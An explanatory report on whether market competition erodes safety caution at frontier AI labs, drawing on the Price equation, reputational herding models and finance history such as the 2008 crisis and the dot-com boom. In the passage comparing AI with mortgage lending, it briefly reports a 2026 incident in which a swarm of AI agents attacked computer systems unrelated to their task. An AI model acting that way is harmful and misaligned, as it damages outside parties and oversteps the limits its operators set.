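# Do Markets Punish Caution? Competitive Selection Among Frontier AI Developers and Their Funders

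## What it means for competition to select against caution

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for money, computing power, researchers and customers. Critics, and some of the people who run these companies, argue that this competition works against safety. A developer that holds back a model or spends heavily on making it safe grows more slowly than its rivals, they say, and its investors fall behind too. If that is right, the industry becomes less careful over time even if nobody in it wants this. The reasoning is modeled on evolutionary biology, and much of the evidence comes from finance, above all from the mortgage lending that ended in the 2008 crisis.

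### The labs and their funders

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers at the end of 2025. A lab's funders are the venture capital firms, shareholders and lenders whose money it depends on, along with the cloud and chip companies that both invest in labs and sell to them. The roles overlap in companies such as Google, which owns one frontier lab, Google DeepMind, and has invested billions of dollars in another, Anthropic.

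Labs need so much money because they have to pay for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run their models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, and the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, by Epoch AI's estimate, and only a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor who can see what worked may skip much of that exploration and match the result for a fraction of the price, so the leading lab cannot rely on one good model for long.

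Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Sales now cover a good part of such spending, but the labs have committed to buy far more than they can yet pay for. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) used the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares, to put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. Funders and future customers will have to supply the difference.

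### What caution costs

Caution here means giving up capability, speed or revenue to lower the risk of serious harm. A safety measure that requires no such sacrifice does not count. A lab may later recover what it gave up, through customers' trust or an avoided accident, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

The most direct sacrifice is time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic and committed it to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others, but made no such commitment on the essay's other two steps. A lab that limited its rate of progress alone would fall behind, and Amodei's plan calls for the whole industry to adopt such limits together.

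A lab can also withhold a finished model or sell it only to some customers. Several labs have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Under Meta's framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company does not release a model it rates as high-risk and stops developing one it rates as critical. A lab that applied such a rule to a finished model would earn little or nothing on what it had spent. Caution also has smaller daily costs, because filters that screen users' requests and models' answers run on chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

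A lab that refuses one customer's terms can also lose business from others. Anthropic rejected a condition that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order to all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Courts had divided over the designation by the time of the company's prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning in the prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

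### The claim, link by link

The claim that competition selects against caution depends on four steps, each of which can fail: caution slows a lab's growth or cuts its revenue; funders, staff and customers notice; money, people and business move to faster rivals; and the industry's average caution falls.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety. Anthropic has built its strategy on the hope of what it calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy a careful firm's practices because staff and customers reward them. Fear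 of a backlash could also encourage caution. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one comment was that developers will want to avoid an AI "Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 reactor accident that turned much of the American public against nuclear power. But another comment was that market forces will likely push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable.

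Funders mostly notice growth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a start-up that fails to raise its revenue as promised can stall and lose its investors. An investor who leaves over a missed target may have no opinion about safety. Some investors may react to caution itself. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. The benefits of caution are much harder to see than its costs, since an avoided accident does not show up in the quarterly figures. Funders may also have little reason to look for those benefits. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 69,800 words to risks to investors and says little about risks to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's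 IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, thought this gap called for a second kind of prospectus.

Customers, investors and researchers may notice a lab's caution without leaving it. A lab with large reserves can survive a bad year, long contracts keep customers from switching, and founders who control the votes can ignore unhappy shareholders. Researchers may prefer the careful employer. Even when resources do move to the faster lab, average caution falls only if that lab stays as careless as it was.

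### Selection, adaptation and entry

Three processes can lower or raise an industry's average caution, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Selection lowers it when careful firms grow more slowly, fail or never start, even if no firm changes its policy. Adaptation lowers it when existing firms loosen their policies. Entry lowers it when newcomers are less careful than existing firms.

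Sociologists have long contrasted selection with adaptation. In 1977, Hannan and Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations* proposed selection as an alternative to the then dominant view that organisations adapt to their surroundings. It argued that strong inertial pressures hold an organisation's structure in place, so a population of organisations changes largely through competition among its members. Later researchers gave equal weight to changes within existing organisations.

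AI labs seem less inert than that theory implies, at least in their safety policies, which a board can rewrite. Anthropic adapted its policy in February 2026, when it dropped the one commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy that could have blocked a release; its chief science officer cited rivals who were "blazing ahead" as a reason, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Participants also adapted in the simulated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which reports that falling behind drove them to choose unsafe over safe development.

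A formula from evolutionary biology keeps these effects apart. George Price published it in the early 1970s to describe how the average of any trait changes in a population, and economists have since used it to model the evolution of firms, as *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it as a sum of two terms, of which the first is selection. For labs it reads:

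change in average caution through selection = covariance of caution and growth ÷ average growth

Growth here is the factor by which a lab's size multiplies over some period, and size could mean revenue, compute or users. To get the covariance, take each lab's distance from the average caution, multiply it by the lab's distance from the average growth, and average the products, weighting each lab by its size at the start. The result is negative when the more careful labs grow more slowly. Suppose there are two labs of equal size, with caution scored from 0 to 1:

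| | Caution | Growth factor | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 0.8 | 1.5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Fast lab | 0.2 | 2.5 | 50% | 62.5% |

Average caution starts at 0.5 and average growth is 2. The careful lab is 0.3 above average in caution and 0.5 below average in growth, while the fast lab is 0.3 below and 0.5 above, so the product is −0.15 for each. The covariance is therefore −0.15, and dividing it by the average growth of 2 gives −0.075. Average caution falls from 0.5 to 0.425, even though neither lab has failed or changed its policy and the careful lab has grown by half.

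Frank's second term collects the changes within each lab, weighted by growth. If the careful lab cuts its caution from 0.8 to 0.6, the average falls another 0.075 to 0.35, so one moderate change of policy lowers it as much as all the selection in the example. If the fast lab instead raises its caution from 0.2 to 0.32, the average returns to 0.5, which is roughly how a race to the top would work. Strictly, the term includes every effect other than selection, such as that of a law requiring every lab to test its models.

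Price's method traces every later member of a population to an earlier one, so it needs another term to account for new labs. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* describes extensions that allow for arrivals with no ancestors. If each original lab in the example starts at size 1, their combined size reaches 4. A new lab of size 1 and caution 0.1 then lowers average caution from 0.425 to 0.36. The formula doesn't count a careful lab that never found a backer, even though selection eliminated that lab too.

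Nobody can give a real lab's caution a precise score such as 0.8, and the equation would explain little even if somebody could, because it is an identity that holds whatever the causes are. Its critics therefore dismiss it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one, but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from other sources of change. A negative covariance between caution and growth would show that more careful labs had grown more slowly, but not that caution had slowed them. There are so few frontier labs that one company's run of good or bad models could determine whether the covariance is positive or negative. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz pointed mainly to how its models compared with those of its rivals. Average caution can also be a misleading measure of danger, because a single careless lab might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

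### Why mortgage lending is a useful comparison

Through the early 2000s, American mortgage lenders sold on more and more of their home loans. Investment banks pooled the loans and sold claims on the pools to investors around the world, a practice known as securitisation. The original lender collected its fee at once and no longer bore the loss if the borrower stopped paying. Lenders loosened their standards and lent to people with poor credit records, tiny deposits and unchecked incomes. Rising house prices hid the trouble for years, because borrowers who fell behind could refinance or sell. Prices began to fall in 2006, defaults rose, and the banks and funds that had bought the securities, largely with borrowed money, took the losses. Lehman Brothers, a Wall Street investment bank, collapsed in September 2008. Banks stopped trusting one another, and governments rescued much of the financial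 system. Millions of people lost their jobs in the recession that followed, including many who had no connection to the bad loans.

The banking case is useful for thinking about AI because the gains came early, the losses came late and outsiders bore much of the damage. A lender booked its fee when it made the loan, much as a lab starts earning when it releases a model. Any harm from the model may come much later and fall on people who never used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as a market failure because companies have less incentive to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims or taxpayers would bear whatever insurers and the company could not pay. Amodei also draws on banking,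 citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside labs.

The most serious limit of the comparison with lending is the lack of evidence about catastrophic AI accidents. Bad loans are common enough that an analyst can count defaults, compare lenders and estimate what a looser standard will cost. Banking crises have also recurred often enough for economists to study dozens of them, so it is possible to check what became of careful lenders. There is no record of losses from catastrophic AI accidents. The closest evidence is a few warnings, such as the 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, hurting no one and doing little economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but there are no past cases to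 support that figure as there would be for a forecast of mortgage defaults. Labs' own safety frameworks typically set no numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. A funder who wanted to reward caution would therefore struggle to estimate its value.

The industries also differ in how long a lost position lasts. A bank that stayed out of risky mortgages in 2005 could go back to lending once the crash had ruined its competitors. Labs increasingly use their models to build the next ones. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to complete that loop. A lab that held back for a year might struggle to catch up, because its rivals would have spent that year using their models to build better ones.

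## Why managers who fear for their reputation copy the crowd

Competition can make a firm less careful before it loses any customers, because the people who set its policy have their own careers to protect. A manager who departs from common practice and turns out wrong may look incompetent, while one who makes the same mistake as everyone else can blame bad luck. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that worldly wisdom teaches that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed ...".

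Herding means copying others' decisions instead of acting on one's own information. Economists call it reputational herding when managers copy because being wrong alone damages a career more than being wrong along with everyone else. When reputational herding makes an industry less careful, it does so through adaptation, in which existing firms change their behavior, rather than selection, in which careful firms are driven out.

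### Wrong alone and wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built the standard model. Two managers, A and B, consider the same kind of investment, which will turn out either good or bad. Each is either able or not, and neither knows whether they are able. Each receives a private signal, such as a research result. An able manager's signal contains real information about the investment, while a less able manager's signal is noise. Because able managers' signals reflect the same truth, they tend to agree, and when something unforeseeable happens they tend to be wrong together.

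Manager A decides first whether to invest. Manager B sees A's decision, but not the research behind it, and then decides. Once the outcome is known, the labour market revises its opinion of both managers, who care only about that opinion, not the investment's profit. The market judges each manager by whether they were right and whether the two agreed. Agreement counts in a manager's favour because able managers tend to see the same thing, while less able managers act on noise, which matches another manager's signal only by chance.

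Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, works through a simple case in which good and bad investments are equally likely. Suppose also that half of all managers are able, that able managers all see the same signal, and that this signal is right 80% of the time. The others might as well toss a coin each. Among 400 pairs of managers, 100 would then be of each possible kind. If every manager acted on the signal received, the results would be:

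| | Both right | Only B right | Both wrong | Only B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Only A able | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Only B able | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither able | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All pairs | 185 | 75 | 65 | 75 |
| Chance that B is able | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The bottom row shows how observers judge B if they treat decisions as signals. Both managers are wrong in 65 pairs, and B is able in 30 of those, so the probability that B is able is 0.46. B alone is wrong in 75 pairs and is able in only 10 of them, so the probability falls to 0.13. Being wrong therefore does little damage to B's reputation when the other manager is also wrong, but a great deal when B is wrong alone.

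Now suppose that A has invested and B's own signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so the investment is as likely to be good as bad. If B declines, B will be either right alone or wrong alone, and B's reputation will average 0.33. If B copies A, the two will be right or wrong together, and B's reputation will average 0.56, so B invests. Observers who understand B's incentives will realise that B would have copied A whatever B's signal was, and will learn nothing from the agreement. B's reputation will then stay at 0.5, which is still higher than 0.33.

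This costs the employer money. Suppose the investment earns $10 million if it is good and loses $15 million if it is bad. A's good signal raises the chance of success to 65%, so A can expect to gain $1.25 million and is right to invest. B's bad signal brings the chance back down to 50%, so the investment now loses $2.5 million on average, but B invests anyway. The waste grows with more managers. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) points out that everyone copies the first manager to decide, so what the others have learned is never revealed.

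If A had declined, B would have declined too, even with a good signal, so nothing in this arithmetic favours risk. The model explains why firms act alike. If the first firms to decide are careful, fear for reputation will keep the others careful too.

### Shared errors and self-confidence

Scharfstein and Stein argued that herding requires able managers to make the same errors, because otherwise a manager gains nothing by being wrong along with others. In a 2000 comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding requires this only in a special case, which in the example above is when good and bad investments are equally likely.

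Suppose instead that 60% of investments are good and that able managers' signals are independent of one another. Observers now learn nothing about B's ability from A's decision, and they rate B at 0.62 after a correct decision and 0.29 after a wrong one. If A has a good signal and B a bad one, the signals cancel, and the chance that the investment is good remains 60%. B is therefore more likely to be right by investing, and can expect a reputation of 0.48 from copying A and 0.42 from dissenting. Wanting to look competent is enough to make B ignore a bad signal. When able managers do share errors, B also has the motive of sharing the blame.

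Ottaviani and Sørensen also worked out when a manager will dissent. Suppose B has private reasons to be self-confident, such as a record that outsiders haven't seen. In the original example, with shared signals, B dissents only if B's own estimate of the chance of being able exceeds two-thirds. If the signals are independent, 55% is enough. Self-confidence also has a drawback, because some managers with poor information will then contradict the crowd to look able.

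### Copying others for what they know

People also copy one another when they have no career at stake. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. The latter three called it an informational cascade, in which people set aside what they know because earlier decisions seem to contain better information.

Bikhchandani and Sharma illustrate herding with a line of investors. Angela's research is favourable, so she invests. Bob's is favourable too, and he also invests. Claire's is unfavourable, but she can infer that Angela's was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she invests against her own findings. David learns nothing from Claire's choice, because she would have invested whatever her research showed. That leaves him in the same position as Claire, so he invests too, as does everyone after him. If each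 person's research is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time, compared with 45% for someone deciding alone, so the crowd gains little from its combined research.

A cascade breaks easily because everyone in it wants to be right and knows that it rests on the research of two or three people. A modest piece of public news or one well-informed newcomer can end it, since Claire will stop investing as soon as she thinks the investment is more likely bad than good.

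Manager B needs far stronger evidence to dissent than an investor in a cascade does. Suppose B learns new facts that count against the investment but reveal nothing about either manager's ability. With the reputations in the table, dissent benefits B only once B is about 88% sure that the investment is bad. An investor in a cascade who was 70% sure would decline to invest, while a manager worried about reputation would still invest. Bikhchandani and Sharma call reputational herding fragile too, since the whole crowd depends on one manager's signal, and overwhelming evidence would end it. But evidence that makes the investment only somewhat more likely to be bad than good can stop a cascade without changing the decisions of managers who fear for their reputations.

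Both theories assume that everyone can invest at the same price. On a stock exchange, early buyers push the price up, which gives later investors with bad news a reason to stay out. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that cascades never start in a simple market like this, though they can occur when traders don't know how well informed the others are. It is less clear how much moving prices would weaken reputational herding. Bank loans and private funding rounds are closer to the fixed-price assumption than listed shares are.

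### Why bankers loosen credit together

The basic model favours neither risk nor caution, so it cannot by itself explain a lending boom. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, added two features of banking: managers care about how the market will judge them in the near future, and bad loans take time to show.

Outsiders see a bank's earnings long before they can tell its good loans from its bad ones. A manager can keep earnings up by renewing loans to borrowers who cannot repay, and can keep making new loans so that the bank does not seem short of opportunities. While other banks report healthy profits, a manager who admits losses looks incompetent, so each manager keeps lending this way. In 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, compared this predicament to dancing while the music plays. When a downturn forces many banks to report losses, outsiders blame the economy.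 Managers can then write off bad loans and tighten lending standards, the tests a borrower must pass to get a loan, with little damage to their reputation. As a result, banks across the industry loosen and tighten credit more than the condition of borrowers justifies.

Rajan tested the theory against the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s and found the evidence consistent with both its assumptions and its predictions. Many of the region's banks had grown fast, mainly by lending against commercial property. O'Keefe described in the US deposit insurer's *FDIC Banking Review* how a collapse in property prices and a regional recession then caused numerous banks to fail. However, this was one crisis in one region, and reputation was not the only influence on lending. Banks that had lost money also had to meet their capital requirements, which oblige a bank to fund a minimum share of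 its assets with its owners' money. Many shrank to comply, and would have cut lending even if their managers had not cared about their reputations.

Later data show more directly that banks follow one another. Gaggl and Valderrama (2014), in *Did Banks Lend in Herds During 2000–2008?*, used monthly records of Austrian banks' loans to individual firms. When other banks raised their average lending to a firm by €1,000, a typical bank raised its own lending to that firm by about €116 the month after. The estimate controls for differences among borrowers and banks and for economy-wide events. Banks also copied one another's choice of risk classes, and did so more between 2003 and 2005, when interest rates were low. Gaggl and Valderrama connect this to Rajan's model, in which managers herd only if they expect to lose little money or reputation from bad loans, since cheap credit makes future losses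 easier to cover. But their figures do not show why banks followed one another. A bank might lend more to a firm because it trusted a competitor's judgement, which would be closer to a cascade.

Supervisors can also make it safer for a bank to resemble its rivals. In *Regulatory discretion and banks' pursuit of "safety in similarity"*, Stever and Wilcox (2007) studied the 30 largest US banks from 1976 to 2005. When the rest of the industry was weak, a bank reported smaller loan losses than would be expected from its own accounts. Stever and Wilcox argue that supervisors are more lenient with banks when many are in trouble at once. After Mexico defaulted on its debts in 1982, for example, US officials did not make banks set aside large reserves immediately, apparently because some big banks might have proved insolvent.

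In weak periods the banks also moved their risk-taking closer to the industry average. Other financial companies showed almost no such tendency, although their managers have careers to protect too, so lenient supervision is the likelier cause in this case. Lenient supervision can't explain the boom half of Rajan's cycle, because the banks in this study converged when the industry was weak. The evidence that supervisors relax in bad times is also mixed. Stever and Wilcox cite an earlier study of thousands of US banks, which found that examiners became slightly stricter between 1989 and 1992.

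### Who pays for standing apart

The best evidence that careers are at stake comes from investment funds. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found that poor performance was more likely to cost young managers of American mutual funds their jobs than older ones. Young managers were also more likely to be dismissed if they had spread their money across industries in an unusual way, even after accounting for their results. Accordingly, they held more conventional portfolios than their older colleagues. This fits the model, because employers have seen little of a young manager's work, and a single mistake that other managers didn't make can change their minds. When funds dismiss unconventional managers, selection also happens within the firm, because the managers who remain are the ones who conform.

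Age comes with differences in experience and wealth, so a change in one person's standing is a better test of reputation's effect. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, compared stock analysts who won a professional award with runners-up of similar ability. The winners herded less afterwards. Yan argues that a strong reputation makes analysts more confident in their own signals and protects them if they are wrong. Analysts who move to a new employer, where they have yet to prove themselves, herd strongly in their forecasts, according to *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026). That study suggests unfamiliar surroundings as a possible cause, and found no significant effect on the forecasts' accuracy.

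A good reputation can make people more likely to follow others. John Graham's *Herding Among Investment Newsletters* (1999) found that newsletters with strong reputations were more likely to follow the recommendations of Value Line, a leading investment adviser, because they had more to lose. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives a similar result. If 80% of managers are able instead of half, a manager has to be about 95% sure of being able before dissent is worthwhile. The effect of a good reputation seems to depend on whether it can survive a mistake. An analyst keeps an award after a bad forecast, but a newsletter that relies on its recent advice to attract subscribers may lose them.

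Pay can also make dissent worthwhile. In the example with two managers, B gets a reputation of 0.53 for being the only one who is right. That figure would have to rise to about 0.98 to make dissent as attractive as copying. An employer could get the same effect by paying a large bonus to a manager who alone makes the correct decision, but this would also tempt managers with poor information to gamble on being different.

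### An investor who declines and a lab chief who delays

The evidence comes from bankers, fund managers and stock analysts, so applying it to AI is inference. A partner at a venture capital firm might have doubts about a frontier lab's safety and think of declining its next funding round, which competing firms are joining. If the lab's value then collapses, those firms lose money together and can tell their clients that nobody saw it coming. But if its value soars, the partner will have missed a gain that competitors made, and clients may take their money elsewhere.

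Being right to reject what everyone else is buying would not help the partner much either, since it only avoids a loss. Venture capitalists can make a fortune by buying what everyone else has rejected, so the model might predict plenty of dissent in their choice of start-ups. It predicts much less dissent when dissenting means not investing.

The head of a lab faces a similar choice when internal tests suggest that a new model is dangerous and a rival has just released one of similar ability. If the lab waits and the rival's model does no harm, the board may see the delay as a misjudgement that lost months of sales. If both labs release and both get into trouble, each can say that the whole industry had judged the risk acceptable. In Yan's model, experts herd more when their information is highly correlated. Labs that rely on similar safety tests would tend to miss the same dangers, so their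 heads would have more reason to follow one another if the model applies to them.

AI also differs from Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which everyone eventually learns how an investment would have turned out, even if nobody made it. A lab chief who holds back an AI system for six months and then releases it with better safeguards may have prevented a disaster, but nobody will ever know, so the chief can be right without getting the credit that manager B gets for being right alone.

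However, the head of a lab that releases a dangerous model cannot always count on sharing the blame. A catastrophe might well start with a single lab's model. The public and the courts would then blame the head of that lab alone, even if every competitor had taken the same risk and been luckier. Copying other labs gives the most protection when the damage is widespread or hard to trace to one company, and to investors who hold stakes in several labs.

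Labs and their funders read the same research and see the same demand, so if they move in step, they may have reached the same conclusion separately rather than copied each other to protect their reputations. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding, and warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from deliberate copying in the data. Labs also lose revenue when they delay a release, which gives them a reason to keep pace regardless of how a delay would affect their chief's reputation.

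The theory suggests some possible exceptions. A founder who controls the votes cannot be dismissed for an unpopular delay, and an investor with decades of good results can miss a boom without ruining their reputation. Both should find it easier to act on private doubts than a newly hired executive or a young fund manager. A lab whose customers and staff value caution might also gain from being the only one to hold back. It would then have a reason to advertise its caution, but so might a lab that had merely fallen behind and wanted its slowness to seem principled.

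## How impatient funders remove cautious managers

A manager who doesn't follow the crowd still depends on other people's money. If clients leave for bolder competitors, a cautious manager has less to invest, earns lower fees and may have to close. This is selection rather than reputational herding, because clients move their money between managers without any manager changing their views. Clients can cause this without being foolish or even having an opinion about risk.

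### Why clients leave at the worst moment

The standard account is Shleifer and Vishny's *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Arbitrage means buying one asset and selling a similar, more expensive one, expecting the two prices to converge. Shleifer and Vishny argued that a few specialists do most of it, whereas textbooks treat it as riskless and open to anyone. In their account, the specialists use money from clients who know little about the markets involved, so the clients judge them by recent returns.

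Suppose a manager pays $90 for an asset worth $100, and the price then falls to $76. The asset is now a better bargain, but clients see only a loss. They can't tell whether the manager was unlucky, other investors are undervaluing the asset even more, or the manager has little ability. Taking their money out can therefore be rational, even though the expected return has just gone up.

The model links the money a manager has at the end of a period to the results of that period. With its terms rearranged, the equation is:

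F₂ = P + (a − 1) × (P − F₁)

F₁ is the money under management at the start, F₂ is the money under management at the end, and P is the value of the original portfolio at the end, including any cash. P − F₁ is the gain or loss, and a measures how strongly clients react to it. If a is 1, clients neither add nor withdraw money, so F₂ equals P. If a is greater than 1, they withdraw money after a loss and add money after a gain, in proportion to its size.

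In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, scaled up to dollars, managers start with $200 million, all invested in an asset they bought at $90, and a is 1.2. When the price falls to $76, they lose about $30 million. Clients then withdraw 20 cents for each dollar lost, or about $6 million, which leaves about $164 million. Holding the asset until its price reaches $100 would now earn 31% instead of 11%, but the managers have to sell some of it to pay for the withdrawals.

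A confident manager could try to keep clients by offering to bear part of any further loss. Shleifer and Vishny doubted that this would work, because managers have limited wealth to pledge and less able ones could make the same offer. They saw the mechanism in 1990 and 1991, when American bank shares fell sharply and many funds that specialise in cheap shares bought them. Prices kept falling, and many of these funds lost most of their money and had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds did not last long enough to benefit.

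### A cautious fund in a boom

The same reasoning applies to a fund that stays out of a boom, if clients compare its returns with the market's. Suppose the market rises 10% a year while a cautious fund earns nothing, and clients withdraw 2% of its assets for every percentage point it lags. The fund then loses a fifth of its assets each year. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a crash each year.

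| Year | Assets left if no crash has come | Chance that the crash has come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 41% | 59% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |

After three years, investors have withdrawn about half the assets, and the chance that the crash has come is 49%. If the firm needs 60% of its original assets to cover its costs, it is slightly more likely than not to close before a crash proves it right. The average wait for a crash is five years, by which time investors would have withdrawn two-thirds of the money.

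Whether the departing clients are making a mistake depends on the size of the crash. Four years of 10% gains and one 40% crash average out to zero, which is what the cautious fund earns. Clients should stay if they expect a deeper fall and leave if they expect a shallower one, since staying out of the market would then be a mistake even if the manager is right that a crash is coming.

### Who stayed out of technology shares

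Between early 1998 and March 2000, the most expensive shares on Nasdaq, the American exchange favoured by technology companies, roughly quadrupled in price. By the end of 2000 they had lost more than half of those gains. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the holdings of 53 managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people. These managers were well placed to resist the boom because they could bet on prices falling, but they joined it. In March 2000 the expensive Nasdaq shares made up 31% of their share portfolios, compared with 21% of the market as a whole, and their returns showed no sign that they had offset this with bets on a fall.

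Two of the largest firms took opposite positions on technology shares in 1999. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold virtually all of its holdings, while Soros Fund Management, which ran the Quantum Fund, raised technology shares from less than 20% of the fund's portfolio to about 60% in a single quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that Quantum then attracted new money. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets in Tiger's Jaguar fund in the last three months of the year, even though Tiger had lengthened the notice they had to give. Robertson announced on 30 March 2000 that Tiger would close, just as technology shares began to fall sharply.

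In *Julian Robertson Closing Letter To Investors*, Robertson (2000) called the boom a "Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse" but admitted he had no advantage in predicting when it would end. Clients had withdrawn $7.7 billion since August 1998, when Tiger's funds held about $21 billion. Karchmer (2000), in *Tiger Management closes*, reported that only about $6 billion remained, so investment losses must have shrunk the funds by roughly as much as withdrawals did. Karchmer traced the start of the decline to a $2 billion loss on a bet against the Japanese yen, so clients had more than Tiger's caution to complain about.

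Robertson was right about technology shares, and he did well with his own money, which no investor could withdraw. His personal fortune more than doubled between 2000 and 2015, according to *Julian Robertson's second dalliance with investors disappoints* (Delevingne, 2015). He began taking outside money again in 2010, but within five years two of his three new ventures had closed and the third had shrunk as investors left.

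Quantum's manager, Stanley Druckenmiller, joined the boom and still resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. He knew that technology shares were too expensive but expected the rise to last longer. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) quotes him as saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Clients pulled money out of Quantum too, but the firm survived.

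By 1996 Tony Dye, chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a large London fund manager owned by the Swiss bank UBS, had begun moving clients' money out of shares and into cash. Share prices kept rising, and in 1999 the firm's performance ranked 66th among 67 British institutional managers, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008). Its assets fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion, according to the Telegraph's obituary of Dye, quoted in *Tony Dye RIP*. Khan Phillips wrote three years later that UBS had feared a mass exodus of investors. Dye left in early 2000, and the market turned within a month. The firm called his departure early retirement, but The Independent called it a sacking.

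Being right did little to help Dye. UBS dropped the Phillips & Drew name and its investment approach within three years. Dye started a new fund that grew to about $400 million, but The Independent reported that it had shrunk to $70 million by the time he stepped back because of illness. Another obituary, *Tony Dye* (2008), said that hundreds of managers who had followed the herd and been wrong kept their jobs.

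The American firm GMO survived the same boom and prospered. Its co-founder, Jeremy Grantham, recalled in a 2026 interview (Excess Returns, *Full Transcript*) that the firm lost about half its business in two and a quarter years. *GMO's Grantham bets against irrational markets* (2012) put the loss at 40% of clients. Grantham said many of the officials who dealt with GMO agreed that shares were dangerously expensive, but their investment committees forced them to dismiss the firm. Near the peak, one client moved half its money to a manager who invested in fast-growing companies. Within 21 months, that half was worth half as much as the money the client had left with GMO.

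None of the clients who left came back. But new clients admired GMO for holding its position, and its assets rose from $22 billion to $165 billion in the four years after the market bottomed in 2002. Grantham suspected that few of the new clients realised they too might have fired GMO during the boom.

### Why those who knew better waited

Brunnermeier and Nagel thought the hedge funds knew that technology shares were too expensive, because the funds tended to sell individual shares before their prices collapsed. The technology shares the funds held beat similar ones by about 4.5% a quarter, although twelve quarters of data are too few to rule out luck. Other evidence also suggests that professionals knew. In *How to survive betting against the bull*, Grantham (2012) told clients that in 1998 and 1999 he had asked about 1,100 professionals whether share prices would fall back to a more normal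 multiple of company earnings. Only seven said no, and all agreed that such a fall would mean a major slump.

Abreu and Brunnermeier explain why people who know that prices are too high might still buy. In their model, share prices begin to outgrow the shares' real value at an unknown date. Well-informed investors notice this one after another, and none knows whether they noticed early or late. No investor is big enough to bring the price down alone. The boom ends once enough of them have sold, so only some can sell in time.

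Each investor therefore must choose when to sell. Selling early is safe but gives up further gains, and waiting too long means losing everything the boom added. The best plan is to stay until the expected loss from a crash outweighs the expected gain from another period of growth. In the earlier example, with gains of 10% and a crash of 40%, an investor would stay as long as the chance of a crash that year seemed lower than 20%. If investors' opinions about timing differ enough, the boom can continue long after all of them know that prices are too high. Even news that contains little information can end the boom, because everyone sees it at once and can sell together.

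In Shleifer and Vishny's model, cautious managers lack the money to correct prices. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's, investors have enough money between them but don't coordinate their selling. Both problems were present in 1999. The largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion each, while Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion. By leaving early, Tiger and Dye gave up the gains without ending the boom any sooner.

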